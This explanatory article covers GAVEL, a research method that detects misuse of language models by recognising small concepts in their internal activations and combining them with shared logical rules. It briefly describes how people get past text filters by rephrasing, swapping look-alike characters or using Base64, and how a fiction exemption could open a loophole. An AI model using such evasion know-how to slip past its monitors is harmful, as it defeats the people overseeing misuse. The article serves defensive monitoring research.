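# GAVEL: detecting misuse of language models with shared rules over their internal activations

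## What was announced, and what it means to read a model's activations

GAVEL is a method for detecting misuse of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by examining the numbers the model computes while processing text. It searches those numbers for signs of small activities and topics, such as making a threat or discussing tax, and raises an alarm when they occur in a combination that someone has written as a rule. The name stands for Governance via Activation-based Verification and Extensible Logic. Six researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel and Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham in India developed it. The security press reported on it in late July 2026, shortly before Black Hat USA, an annual security conference in Las Vegas.

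SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), a news brief of 29 July that credits the trade site Dark Reading, reported that "offensive-security researchers" would present a "model-agnostic" method of analysing activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, at the conference. The brief's example was phishing, in which messages trick people into giving away passwords or money. Most existing detectors of this kind look for a broad category such as "cybercrime", whereas GAVEL would look for smaller elements, such as "create content" and "personal information", occurring together. SC Media said the method works across languages and can detect malicious intent even when someone has reworded a request to get past a content filter. It also said the method is still a research project and would complement existing defences.

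GAVEL is "model-agnostic" only in part. The rules and the example sentences that define each small concept are text, so anyone can reuse them with another model. But the detector, the small network that recognises the concepts, works on one model only. Different models represent the same idea with different numbers, so an operator has to train a new detector for each model.

Activation monitoring predates *GAVEL* (2026), though SC Media also presented the move from text to internals as the new part. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues cite activation classifiers dating back to 2016, and they treat activation monitoring as an established practice with faults to fix. They claim novelty for their rule-based approach, which breaks behaviour down into small named concepts and lets people write logical conditions over those concepts without retraining anything.

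### The conference session and the people behind it

Amanda Rousseau, who writes for the AI security company Straiker, published a guide to the conference, *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), the day before SC Media's brief. The guide lists a session called "Rules for Neural Traffic: A New Defensive Layer for LLMs", by Yisroel Mirsky and others from Ben-Gurion University, scheduled for Wednesday 5 August at 2:35pm. The session was one of more than 100 peer-reviewed briefings that Black Hat had announced for the event.

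This is very probably the session SC Media meant. Mirsky is the corresponding author of the GAVEL paper, and both accounts compare the method to the same rule-sharing tools from network security. But Rousseau never names GAVEL, and the guide's summary describes something different, a layer between users and the model that matches fixed patterns in the stream of text, with an open-source engine called LLMFirewall. That would be a text monitor, which reads only what goes into a model and what comes out, and GAVEL argues that such monitors are too easy to fool. The session may have been meant to cover a second system, but it seems likelier that the summary garbled its description of GAVEL, since "neural traffic" is an odd name for text and a good one for activations.

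The paper predates the news. Shir Rozenfeld, Itay Zloczower, Eyal Lenga and Mirsky at Ben-Gurion wrote it with Rahul Pankajakshan and Gilad Gressel at Amrita, and they posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 27 January 2026. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main academic conferences on machine learning, included *GAVEL* in its 2026 programme. By July, the work had been through academic review, and the team had released its code, a first set of rules and GAVEL Studio, a tool for writing and managing rules. In their ICLR slides, also titled *GAVEL*, Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) credit the European Research Council with funding the work under a grant named "AGI-Safety".

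The press label "offensive-security researchers" is a little misleading. Offensive security means attacking systems, usually with the owner's permission, to find their weak points, whereas GAVEL detects misuse. The label probably comes from Offensive AI Lab, the name under which the code appears. According to the Offensive AI Research Lab's *What is Offensive AI?*, the group dates from 2020 and studies how attackers could use AI so that defenders can prepare countermeasures. Mirsky lists both attacks and defenses on a personal web page, including a "remote keylogging attack" on AI assistants (2024) and Kitsune, a system for detecting network intrusions (2018). The closest forerunner of GAVEL on that list is a 2024 paper with Gressel and Pankajakshan about criminals using language models to automate scams. Three of the nine kinds of misuse the team later tested GAVEL on are scams.

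### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The computation passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for every token, which the layer revises and passes to the next. These lists are the activations. Each list is also a vector, so it can be treated as a point in space. Two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, three give a point in a room, and several thousand give a point in a space that nobody can picture but that follows the same geometry. Rozenfeld and colleagues put the length of the list at roughly 3,000 to 8,000 in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).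 A model with 32 layers and 4,000 numbers at each would produce 128,000 numbers for a single token.

The two main parts of each layer are the feedforward part, which processes each token separately, and the attention part, which mixes information between tokens. GAVEL's detector takes the attention part's result, called the attention output, as its input.

One of the paper's example threats shows why the mixing matters: "You will regret this unless you pay me." The word "pay" is harmless in most sentences. When the model processes it here, the attention part gives each token so far a weight, multiplies that token's vector by the weight, and adds up the results. Suppose that only two tokens get any weight, and that vectors have just two numbers. "Regret" has the vector (2, 0) and a weight of 0.75, and "unless" has the vector (0, 4) and a weight of 0.25. The attention output for "pay" is then

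0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (1.5, 1).

In "You can pay me next week" the same word would get a different vector, because different words precede it. A real model does this many times in parallel at every layer, with different weights each time, and combines the results. The attention output therefore reflects how the model interprets a word in context, which is why GAVEL uses it.

Reading activations requires access to the running model. The company that operates a model has this access, as does anyone who downloads a model and runs it on their own machines. A business that rents a model over the internet normally sees only the input and output text, so it could not install GAVEL or any other activation monitor without the provider's help.

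### From activations to a probe

A person can't tell whether a model is writing a threat by looking at the 4,000 numbers in its activations, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept or behaviour from them.

An imaginary model has activations of just two numbers each. Three threatening sentences give the points (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5), and three harmless sentences give (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). No cut-off on the first number separates the two groups, because the threats have 2, 4 and 6 and the harmless sentences have 1, 3 and 5. The second number fails in the same way. But subtracting the second number from the first gives +1 for every threat and −1 for every harmless sentence, so the diagonal line where the two numbers are equal separates the groups. For a new sentence at (7, 5), the subtraction gives 2, so the probe classes it as a threat.

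Training a probe means finding such a line automatically. The probe computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

where x₁ and x₂ are the two activation numbers, and training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b until threats score above zero and harmless sentences below it. In the example w₁ is 1, w₂ is −1 and b is 0. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score into a probability: 0.5 for a point on the line itself, 0.88 for the new sentence with its score of 2. With a real model the sum has thousands of terms, and the line becomes a flat surface in a space of thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. Some researchers replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can learn a curved boundary, and GAVEL's detector is a network of this sort.

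A simpler method, which needs no training, is to subtract the average of the harmless sentences, (3, 4), from the average of the threats, (4, 3). The result, (1, −1), is a concept vector, an arrow pointing from "harmless" towards "threat". Here it matches the probe's weights, though on real data the two can differ. Researchers also add or subtract such vectors while a model is running to change its behaviour, which is called steering.

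A probe detects whatever separates its two groups of examples, which may not be what its makers intended. If every threatening sentence in the training set mentioned money and no harmless one did, a probe for money would separate the two groups as well as a probe for threats. This is Rozenfeld and colleagues' main criticism of existing practice. They argue that a detector trained on a general hate-speech dataset will also flag innocent conversations about ethnic cultures.

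SC Media and the authors' slides both use the word "intent", which can also mislead. A high score means only that the activations resemble those from the training examples. A model helping a novelist write a blackmailer's letter is also writing a threat, so its activations might look much like those of a model helping a real blackmailer.

### How to score a monitor

Most of the evidence about GAVEL and its rivals consists of a few standard measures, which are easiest to follow with example counts. For each kind of misuse, the GAVEL team tested on 100 conversations containing misuse and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The example below uses the same totals, but its counts are invented.

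| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 25 out of 500, or 0.05. At that rate, a service that handles a million harmless conversations a day would get 50,000 false alarms a day, each of which a person or another system would have to deal with.

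Plain accuracy, the share of all conversations that the monitor classifies correctly, can be misleading when one group is much larger than the other. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 500 of these 600 conversations, an accuracy of 0.83. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the TPR with the share of harmless conversations that pass unflagged. The monitor in the table gets (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925, and the one that never flags gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

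Those measures all depend on a threshold. Most monitors give each conversation a score and raise an alarm when the score is high enough, so lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless conversations. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. For example, if two violations score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless conversations score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the violation has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

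AUC measures only how well a monitor ranks harmful conversations above harmless ones, so a monitor with a high AUC can still be useless. Comparing monitors also requires the FPR, the share of harmless conversations they flag. On scams that impersonate an online shop's customer support, CAST, one of the older activation methods in the GAVEL paper, had an AUC of 0.94 but flagged 96% of the harmless conversations. It ranked the scams above the harmless conversations most of the time, but its threshold was set far too low.

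### Rules, probes or plain text

In GAVEL, Rozenfeld and colleagues propose that operators detect small concepts in activations and share written rules that combine them. The more common way to use activations is to collect many examples of a whole category of misuse, such as cybercrime, and train one probe to recognise it, so nobody has to work out in advance which smaller concepts make up the category. Many other safeguards check only the text, using either a purpose-built filter such as Meta's Llama Guard or a judge model, which is a second language model told what to look for. A text monitor needs no access to the model's internals, and with a judge model the operator can change the policy by editing a paragraph of instructions.

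GAVEL criticizes broad probes mainly for raising false alarms. It argues that a rule can require several things at once, such as ethnicity and hate speech together, so that talk about ethnicity alone doesn't trigger it. That is plausible, but it depends on how precisely the rule is written. Read literally, SC Media's phishing example, which combines "create content" and "personal information", would also match someone asking for help with a CV.

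The main objection to text monitors is that misuse can be disguised. Pankajakshan and colleagues point out that people get past text-based rules by rephrasing, swapping in look-alike characters, or encoding a request in Base64, which turns any data into a string of ordinary letters, digits and symbols. They are betting that the model has to work out what the request means in order to comply, and that the meaning will then show up in the activations however the request is written. A good judge model is much harder to fool than a list of forbidden words, though. Rozenfeld and colleagues found that GPT-4 as the judge did as well as GAVEL when the misuse was in plain text, so the case for monitoring activations depends on how often misuse is disguised and how well activation monitors detect it when it is.

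Text monitors start with an advantage in reuse, because every chatbot produces text and one monitor can serve them all. Probes and GAVEL's detector both need retraining for each new model. GAVEL argues that its texts and rules carry over, but so do the several hate speech datasets that researchers already share. GAVEL would add the ability to recombine concepts. Once someone has built the examples for "threaten", other people can use them in a rule about tax scams and in another about racist abuse, without collecting a new dataset for either. How useful this is depends on whether a concept that one team defined for one purpose still works in a rule that a different team writes for another.

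## How GAVEL recognises small concepts in activations

A concept can be used in several rules only if its detector responds to that concept and little else. Broad training data makes this harder. Besides the hate-speech detector that flags talk about ethnic cultures, Rozenfeld and colleagues describe a detector trained on a general "untruthfulness" dataset, which may flag someone writing a story.

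Broad datasets are also hard to adapt to a specific policy. Suppose a company wants to stop its chatbot from copying one film studio's characters. If no existing dataset matches that policy, the company has to build one, collect thousands of activations from it and train a detector, then retrain whenever the policy changes. When a detector trained on broad data raises a false alarm, the operator may see only a label such as "hate speech", with no indication of which words triggered it.

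The complaint about explanations is weaker than the other two, because a probe for a whole category can also score every token. The category classifier that the team built for comparison did read activations token by token. Small concepts mainly give the operator a more informative label, showing that a phrase looked like a threat, not just that it looked like a scam.

GAVEL relies on the assumption that harmful behaviour emerges from combinations of smaller patterns, which Rozenfeld and colleagues argue in their conference slides that broad labels are too crude to capture. This assumption fits a scammer who threatens people over unpaid tax, because tax comes up in plenty of innocent conversations and its combination with a threat reveals the scam. The assumption fits racist abuse less well, because the hatred is most of the harm and doesn't break down much further.

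### The 23 cognitive elements

The basic unit GAVEL detects is the cognitive element, which Rozenfeld and colleagues define as "an interpretable unit of model behavior". It can be something the model does, an instruction it gives, a manner it adopts or a topic it deals with. Elements are defined for single tokens, and each token can have none, one or several. The team used 23 elements in four groups.

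| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directives to the user | 7 | "click/enter" (telling the user to click links or buttons); "send/transfer" (getting the user to send or wire something) |
| Tasks | 3 | "create content" (writing posts, articles or reports); "build trust" (trying to establish false credibility or rapport) |
| Behaviours | 6 | "threaten" (intimidation, including threats of legal or tax consequences); "masquerade as human" (claiming human experiences, emotions or memories) |
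| Topics | 7 | "taxation"; "personal information"; "payment tools" (gift cards, cryptocurrency, wire transfers) |

A directive is present only when the model tells the user to do something, so a user who asks how bank transfers work shouldn't trigger "send/transfer". A topic is present whenever it comes up, so "taxation" should be active through most of a conversation about a tax return. This is why the rules always pair a topic with something else.

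The elements vary a lot in breadth. "Incorrect SQL syntax", which covers malformed database queries, is narrow, but "spreading hate speech" is about as broad as the datasets GAVEL criticises. The paper acknowledges that the false alarms return if elements are too broad. Some elements also overlap. "Threaten" includes threats of tax consequences, although "taxation" is a separate element, and "provide/give", which covers asking users for their details, is close in meaning to "personal information". The published definition of "go somewhere" repeats the one for "download/install", apparently because of a copying error. Such errors matter more than usual here because other people are supposed to reuse the vocabulary.

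### From sentences to activations

Teaching the detector an element starts with an excitation dataset, a set of short texts that express that element. The one for "threaten" contains sentences such as "If you don't come now I will get angry". People can write these texts by hand or generate them with a language model. The GAVEL team generated all of theirs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and trained on 300 samples per element, or 6,900 in total.

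Rozenfeld and colleagues put each sentence inside an instruction and give it to the model that the operator wants to monitor. For "threaten", the model receives "Think about making threats while revising the following", and then the sentence. The model writes its own version, and GAVEL records the activations for the tokens it generates. Rozenfeld and colleagues also tried recording activations while the model read the sentence alone, which they call prefilling, but these often matched the intended element only weakly. The idea of prompting a model to consider a concept while recording its activations comes from 2023 work by Andy Zou and colleagues.

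The instruction makes the model produce a threat, whereas prefilling only makes it read one. Producing a threat is closer to what the detector will have to recognise later. The instruction also names the concept, which should make the concept more prominent in the activations.

Research outside GAVEL suggests that telling a model to think about a named concept can activate that concept internally, even when the text shows no sign of it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models were told to write one sentence while thinking about something unrelated to it, such as aquariums. All the models represented the concept more strongly than a baseline. In two of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation had faded back to the baseline by the final layer, so it had effectively no influence on the words they wrote.

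This result also points to a possible weakness. A model that thinks about aquariums while writing about something else isn't doing anything with aquariums. Similarly, GAVEL's detector might learn the trace of an instruction to think about threats rather than the activity of making them, and scammers won't include that instruction in their prompts.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, deliberately avoid such cues. They built reusable datasets for four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy), and they feed the examples to the model without naming the concept. To compensate, they write the examples in matched pairs. Both examples in a pair imitate the structure of the same sentence from an old book, but only one expresses the concept. In one pair for ambition, one person aims to reach a million followers this year, while another needs the followers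 to see a post. A probe can't separate the two by sentence structure or by an instruction.

The best reply is that GAVEL's detector also works on ordinary conversations, which contain no instruction to think about anything. It couldn't do that if it had learned only the trace that such an instruction leaves. It's still unclear whether matched pairs would have given cleaner elements.

### Stacking the layers

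For every token that the model generates, GAVEL takes the attention output from each of several neighbouring layers and joins these lists end to end. If a_t⁽ˡ⁾ is the attention output for token t at layer l, and Λ is the chosen set of layers, the stacked vector is

r_t = concat(a_t⁽ˡ⁾ for every l in Λ), with length D = |Λ| × d,

where |Λ| is the number of layers and d is the length of each list. With three layers and lists of two numbers, (1.5, 1), (0, 2) and (3, −1) would become (1.5, 1, 0, 2, 3, −1).

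Many earlier methods average the layers, which here would give (1.5, 0.67). Averaging keeps the vector short but discards which layer each number came from, and two different patterns can have the same average. Stacking makes the vector much longer. On Mistral-7B, which the team used for most of its tests, the chosen band runs from layer 13 to layer 26, so each token has 14 layers of 4,096 numbers, or 57,344 numbers in total.

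### The detector

The detector is a small neural network made of gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers that it updates after each item. For every number in the memory it computes a candidate replacement from the new item and the old memory, and a gate z between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the candidate to accept:

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate.

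If the old value is 0.2, the candidate is 1.0 and z is 0.75, the new value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.8. With z near 0, the old value would barely change. Another gate controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate. Training sets the weights that compute the gates and the candidate, so the network learns what to keep and what to overwrite.

GAVEL's detector has three stacked GRU layers with 256 memory values each. It reads the conversation in segments of five tokens, because a phrase like "you will regret this" is easier to recognise as a threat than any of its words alone. The attention outputs already carry some context, though, and Rozenfeld and colleagues say other kinds of classifier would work in the same framework.

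For each token, GAVEL's detector treats each of the 23 elements as a separate yes-or-no question and gives each its own probability, so the probabilities need not add up to one. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for "threaten", 1.5 for "taxation" and −3 for "SQL query crafting". Applying the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to each score s gives 0.88, 0.82 and 0.05, so both relevant elements can be present at once. Many classifiers have to choose a single answer, so they divide a total probability of one among the options. With the usual formula for doing this, the same scores would give 0.62, 0.38 and 0.00, and "taxation" would look doubtful only because "threaten" scored higher.

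The training penalty, binary cross-entropy, is also calculated separately for each element. If an element is labelled present, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the detector's probability for it. If it is labelled absent, the penalty is −ln(1 − p). Confident wrong answers therefore receive the largest penalties. The team used 80% of the samples for training and held back the other 20%.

The paper presents it as an advantage that GAVEL needs no harmless conversations for training. Each element's negative examples are the examples of the other 22 elements. The detector therefore learns to tell a threat from a tax question or a database query, but no training examples show it how a threat differs from a firm, legitimate demand. Abdelwahab and colleagues' matched pairs are meant to teach that kind of close distinction. They also take more work, since the four datasets hold between 8,296 and 15,350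 examples each, compared with GAVEL's 300.

It also means that every training sample carries exactly one element, whereas in ordinary use many tokens carry none. The detector has to give low probabilities to a kind of text that was absent from its training data, so results depend heavily on the threshold above which an element counts as present. The team set these thresholds with 20 checked dialogues for each element and 50 misuse conversations for each of the nine kinds of misuse, all separate from the test data. This adds 460 dialogues for the 23 elements and 450 misuse conversations, so the method saves less data than it first appears to.

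New rules need no retraining, but a new element does, because the detector has no output for it.

### Testing the design choices

Rozenfeld and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments that change one part of a system to see how much it contributes. One compared three ways of eliciting activations: plain prefilling, an instruction to revise the sentence, and the full instruction that also names the element. GAVEL recognised elements most accurately with the full instruction.

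The high accuracy is good evidence for the wording if the test texts were ordinary text. It would be much less surprising if they were held-out sentences wrapped in the same instruction, because the prompt would then contain the name of the right answer.

Another ablation replaced the attention outputs with activations from the feedforward part of the same layers. The attention outputs did better on average, with a mean TPR of 95.5% against 82.3% over the nine kinds of misuse, but the results for individual kinds were uneven.

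| | Feedforward part | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, racism | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| TPR, tax scams | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| TPR, phishing | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| TPR, SQL injection | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| FPR, online-shop scams | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| FPR, racism | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| FPR, general harmless data | 0.204 | 0.010 |

Racism alone accounts for more than half of the difference between the two means. Without it, the means are 95.0% and 88.8%, so attention still leads, but by about six points instead of thirteen. Arguably, the better reason to choose attention is that the false alarm rate on general harmless data drops from about one in five to one in a hundred.

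In the ablation, attention outputs worked better than "hidden states", the paper's term for the hidden layer inside the feedforward part. The term can mislead because it often refers to the main list of numbers that each layer revises and passes on. Many probes read that list, and it is the most common alternative to attention outputs, but the ablation doesn't test it. The feedforward lists are four times as long as the attention outputs, so a detector that reads them has many more weights to fit from the same 300 samples per element. This could explain some of its extra noise.

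To choose layers, the team trained detectors on four bands of neighbouring layers in Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. Layers 13 to 26 gave the best combination of detection and false alarms. (Elsewhere the paper gives the range as 13 to 27, perhaps because programmers often write ranges that exclude their end point.) Earlier research had also found the middle and later layers best for abstract concepts, and the fading that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes would be a reason to avoid the last few.

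The team compared layers and activation types on the same nine kinds of misuse it later used to evaluate GAVEL. Some of GAVEL's measured performance may therefore come from settings that happen to suit those nine, although this is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those in the table.

### Recognising several elements at once

Each excitation dataset covers one element, but every rule in the paper needs at least two. Rozenfeld and colleagues kept the elements separate so that different people could contribute datasets independently, and because covering the combinations would be impractical. With 23 elements, there are 253 possible pairs and more than eight million combinations.

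The labels cause the difficulty. A sentence like "Pay your tax bill today or face arrest" in the "threaten" dataset would be labelled as containing "threaten" and no other element, including "taxation". If the detector reasonably gives 0.9 for "threaten" and 0.8 for "taxation", the penalty is 0.11 for the first and 1.61 for the second. Training would therefore push the detector to stop detecting "taxation" in the sentence. The more such sentences a dataset contains, the more the detector learns to treat elements as mutually exclusive. Such sentences are likely because the definitions of "threaten" and "taxation" overlap.

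The paper's evidence that this doesn't happen, or not badly, is that in 54% of dialogues, at least one token had several elements above their thresholds at the same time. The paper also plots a few cases, including one in which "engage emotionally" and "build trust" rise together while the model grooms a victim.

The count shows that the detector hasn't learned to report only one element at a time. But the count doesn't check the output against labels for individual tokens, so it can't show whether the reported elements were correct. A broken detector that reported all 23 elements in every token would score 100%. Scores for related elements such as "engage emotionally" and "build trust" might also rise together because the detector can't tell them apart.

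The paper is also unclear about which dialogues the 54% refers to. In the main text they are "detected malicious dialogues", but in the appendix they are all conversations in the evaluation set. The difference is large, because the test had 500 harmless conversations for every 100 containing misuse. If the appendix is right and the set had those proportions, then even if every misuse conversation had such a token, they would supply only about 17 of the 54 percentage points, and at least 45% of the harmless conversations would have to have one too. The figure would then be a poor sign of success at detecting misuse, though not necessarily evidence of a fault, since an innocent chat about paying a bill can involve both payment tools and personal information.

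If the main text is right, 46% of the detected misuse conversations had no token with several active elements. GAVEL could still detect them because the rules, as the team ran them, count an element as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation. GAVEL therefore often doesn't need to recognise two elements in the same token, but it does need to recognise each one somewhere in a conversation that also contains the others. The mean TPR of 95.5% is indirect evidence that it usually can. A scam gives the detector many chances to do this, since the tax demand and the threat may come in different sentences.

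A direct test would need text labelled to show where each element occurs. Abdelwahab and colleagues did something like this for single concepts. They generated stories of three ten-sentence paragraphs joined by two linking sentences, and made sure that the concept appeared only in the linking sentences. A language model then labelled every sentence, following instructions that the researchers had refined until its labels matched human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. The researchers ran their probes after every word and compared the output with these labels. In their published example, from Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe's output rises above 0.5 when the added words imply ambition and falls again afterwards.

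The same design would suit GAVEL, using some sentences with a threat, some with tax, some with both and some with neither. It would be interesting to compare how often the detector finds both elements when both are present with how often it finds each one alone.

Another option is to replace hand-made elements with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns, without labels, to re-express a model's activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time. People work out afterwards what each feature seems to stand for. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) built small logical rules from such features for 24 classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B. The rules used fewer than four features on average and reached a mean accuracy of 80.49%, only 1.17 percentage points below a probe that could use all 16,000 features. This approach avoids training on isolated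 elements, but nobody can choose in advance which features the autoencoder will learn. If a policy depends on "masquerade as human" and the autoencoder hasn't learned a feature for it, the operator can't build the rule. Both Rozenfeld's and Abdelwahab's teams give this as a reason for choosing their own concepts.

### Running cost

GAVEL adds little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway and the detector is tiny by comparison. Rozenfeld and colleagues found that, on a single workstation graphics card, Mistral-7B took 31.8 milliseconds per token without GAVEL and 0.21 milliseconds more with it, an increase of less than 1%. Over a 500-token reply, that would add about a tenth of a second.

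The detector uses about 150 MB of the card's memory. A standard GRU network of this shape has around 45 million weights, about 98% of them in the first layer, which takes the 57,344 stacked numbers as input. Each further element adds only a few hundred weights at the output, so a vocabulary of 200 elements would need hardly more memory or computation than one of 23. This doesn't show whether the detector could still tell 200 elements apart.

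These measurements show the delay per token, but a company serving many users at once also cares about how many tokens its machines can produce in total. Spanioli and David tested this for their own method by running 1,000 of their small classifiers at once inside vLLM, a program for serving language models. vLLM still produced 97–98% as many tokens as normal.

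## How the rules are written and enforced

A GAVEL rule pairs a condition with an action. The condition is a Boolean formula that treats each cognitive element as either present or absent and joins the elements with AND, OR and NOT. When the formula becomes true, GAVEL takes the action.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also write the rules in a readable form, "action if condition", modelled on the languages of older security tools such as Snort, which inspects network traffic, and YARA, which searches files for malware. The readable phishing rule is "refuse if" followed by the task of creating content and three elements, at least one of which must also be present. Software is meant to translate each readable rule into exactly one formula. However, the published example lists "grant", the directive to give someone permissions or access, where its formula has "provide/give", the directive to hand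 over information. This looks like a mistake, but a security team that copied the readable version would be running a different rule from the one in the formula.

### What happens when a rule fires

In the paper, GAVEL can stop the model, replace its output with a prepared response, or steer the model away from the behaviour. Rozenfeld and colleagues add a milder option in their slides, only raising an alert. They also show a scam call in which GAVEL ends the session after the model says "I'm from the IRS, if you don't pay…"

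The team tested only detection, meaning whether a rule fires when it should. Its reason is that methods for stopping and steering models already exist and should work with GAVEL's rules unchanged. For stopping, that is probably right, because ending a session requires nothing more from the detector. (If an application displays words as the model generates them, though, the user will already have read the ones that triggered the rule.)

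Steering is less certain because it changes a model's activations while the detector is still reading them. The detector may then receive activations unlike any in its training data, and could miss elements that are present or report ones that aren't. CAST, the older activation method that flagged nearly all the harmless online-shop conversations, already links a condition to a steering vector, but its conditions are whole categories of misuse.

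### The nine rules

The team wrote one rule for each kind of misuse in its tests. In the table, "any directive" means any of the seven instructions to the user: buy, click/enter, download/install, go somewhere, grant/approve, provide/give and send/transfer.

| Misuse | The rule fires when the conversation has contained |
|---|---|
| Phishing | create content AND (click/enter OR provide/give OR personal information) |
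| SQL injection (malicious database queries) | SQL query crafting AND incorrect SQL syntax |
| Reinforcing delusions | conspiratorial AND (engage emotionally OR masquerade as human OR sycophantic) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR spreading hate speech) |
| Election propaganda | create content AND electoral politics |
| Racism | create content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threaten OR spreading hate speech) |
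| Tax scam | threaten AND taxation |
| Romance scam | engage emotionally AND (any directive OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR masquerade as human) |
| Online-shop scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any directive |

Fourteen of the 23 elements appear in more than one rule, so the shared vocabulary provides some of the reuse the team hopes for. "Threaten" appears in three rules and "create content" in four. The SQL rule is the exception. No other rule uses either of its two elements, so GAVEL is close to having a dedicated two-part detector for that kind of misuse.

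None of the nine rules uses NOT. With only AND and OR, detecting another element can trigger a rule but can't stop it from triggering. NOT would let an operator write exceptions. For example, someone could build an element for fiction and exempt it from the racism rule, so that a novelist could write a bigoted character. But a user who wanted racist abuse could then disable the rule by asking for it as a short story. Leaving out NOT makes the rules harder to evade, but it also makes it harder to exempt legitimate uses.

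### From tokens to an alarm

The detector gives a probability for every element at every token, and a rule needs a single yes or no for each element. GAVEL gets this by looking back over a window of the most recent N tokens. At token t the window is

W_t = {max(1, t − N + 1), …, t},

so with N = 100, the window at token 250 runs from token 151 to token 250. GAVEL then builds a presence vector, a list with one entry per element. The entry is 1 if the element has passed its threshold at any token in the window, and 0 if it hasn't. In most of the team's experiments the window covered the whole conversation.

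Suppose a criminal asks a model to write an email that appears to come from the tax office. The table shows the model's output in groups of a few tokens. The presence vector includes only the four elements relevant here, in this order: create content, taxation, click/enter, threaten. The text and the detections are invented.

| The model writes | Elements detected | Presence vector | Rules that have fired |
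|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear taxpayer," | create content | (1, 0, 0, 0) | none |
| "our records show unpaid tax." | create content, taxation | (1, 1, 0, 0) | none |
| "Click here to pay today" | create content, click/enter | (1, 1, 1, 0) | phishing |
| "or officers will arrest you." | create content, threaten | (1, 1, 1, 1) | phishing, tax scam |

The phishing rule fires at the third group, when "click/enter" joins "create content". The tax rule fires at the fourth group, although no single group contains both a threat and a mention of tax.

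The action a rule triggers affects what the operator learns. If the phishing rule stops the model, the model never writes the threat, so the log records phishing but not a tax scam. That hardly matters to the intended victim, but it would mislead someone counting attacks by type.

If the window were shorter and held only the last two groups, "taxation" would have dropped out by the time the threat arrived, and the tax rule would never fire. A scam that builds up over many messages therefore needs a long window. But if the window covers the whole conversation and the rule has no NOT, the rule stays true once it has fired. If its action were steering, the model might still be steered long after the user had moved on to asking about recipes.

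### Scoring a rule instead of answering yes or no

Operators often want to adjust how sensitive a safeguard is, which is awkward when each rule gives only a yes or a no. Rozenfeld and colleagues therefore define a continuous score for a rule that requires k elements. It is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

S = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k)^(1/k).

For the tax rule, if "threaten" and "taxation" both have a probability of 0.9, the score is √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.9. If "threaten" has a probability of 0.1 and "taxation" stays at 0.9, the score is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. An ordinary average would give 0.5 in the second case, which is too high for a tax conversation with no threat in it. Taking the root keeps long and short rules on the same scale. Without it, a rule with two elements at 0.9 would score 0.81 and a rule with three would score 0.73, even though every element has the same probability.

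According to the GAVEL paper, the score falls steeply if any required element is missing, however high the others are. The fall is smaller for longer rules. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.43, so an alarm threshold of 0.4 would correctly reject a tax conversation without a threat but would set off the alarm for a three-part rule with one part missing. Operators would probably need a separate threshold for each rule.

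The formula also covers only rules that join their elements with AND, but six of the nine rules contain an OR. A natural extension is to use the highest probability among the alternatives. If "create content" has a probability of 0.8, and the phishing rule's three alternatives have 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, the score would be √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. To match the presence vector, each probability would have to be the element's highest value in the window.

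### Choosing how narrow an element should be

Elements can be too narrow as well as too broad. An element such as "Demand gift cards for unpaid tax" would be very precise, but it would miss a demand for a wire transfer, and nobody could use it in a rule about romance scams.

Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend working from the top down. The operator first picks a concrete violation, such as "automation of a financial scam over the phone", and avoids umbrella categories like "all phone scams". The operator then chooses a small set of elements that capture what such a scam involves and combines them into a formula. For this example, they suggest "masquerade as human", "threaten" and "payment tools". The advice is based on the team's experience, not on an experiment comparing broad and narrow versions of the same element.

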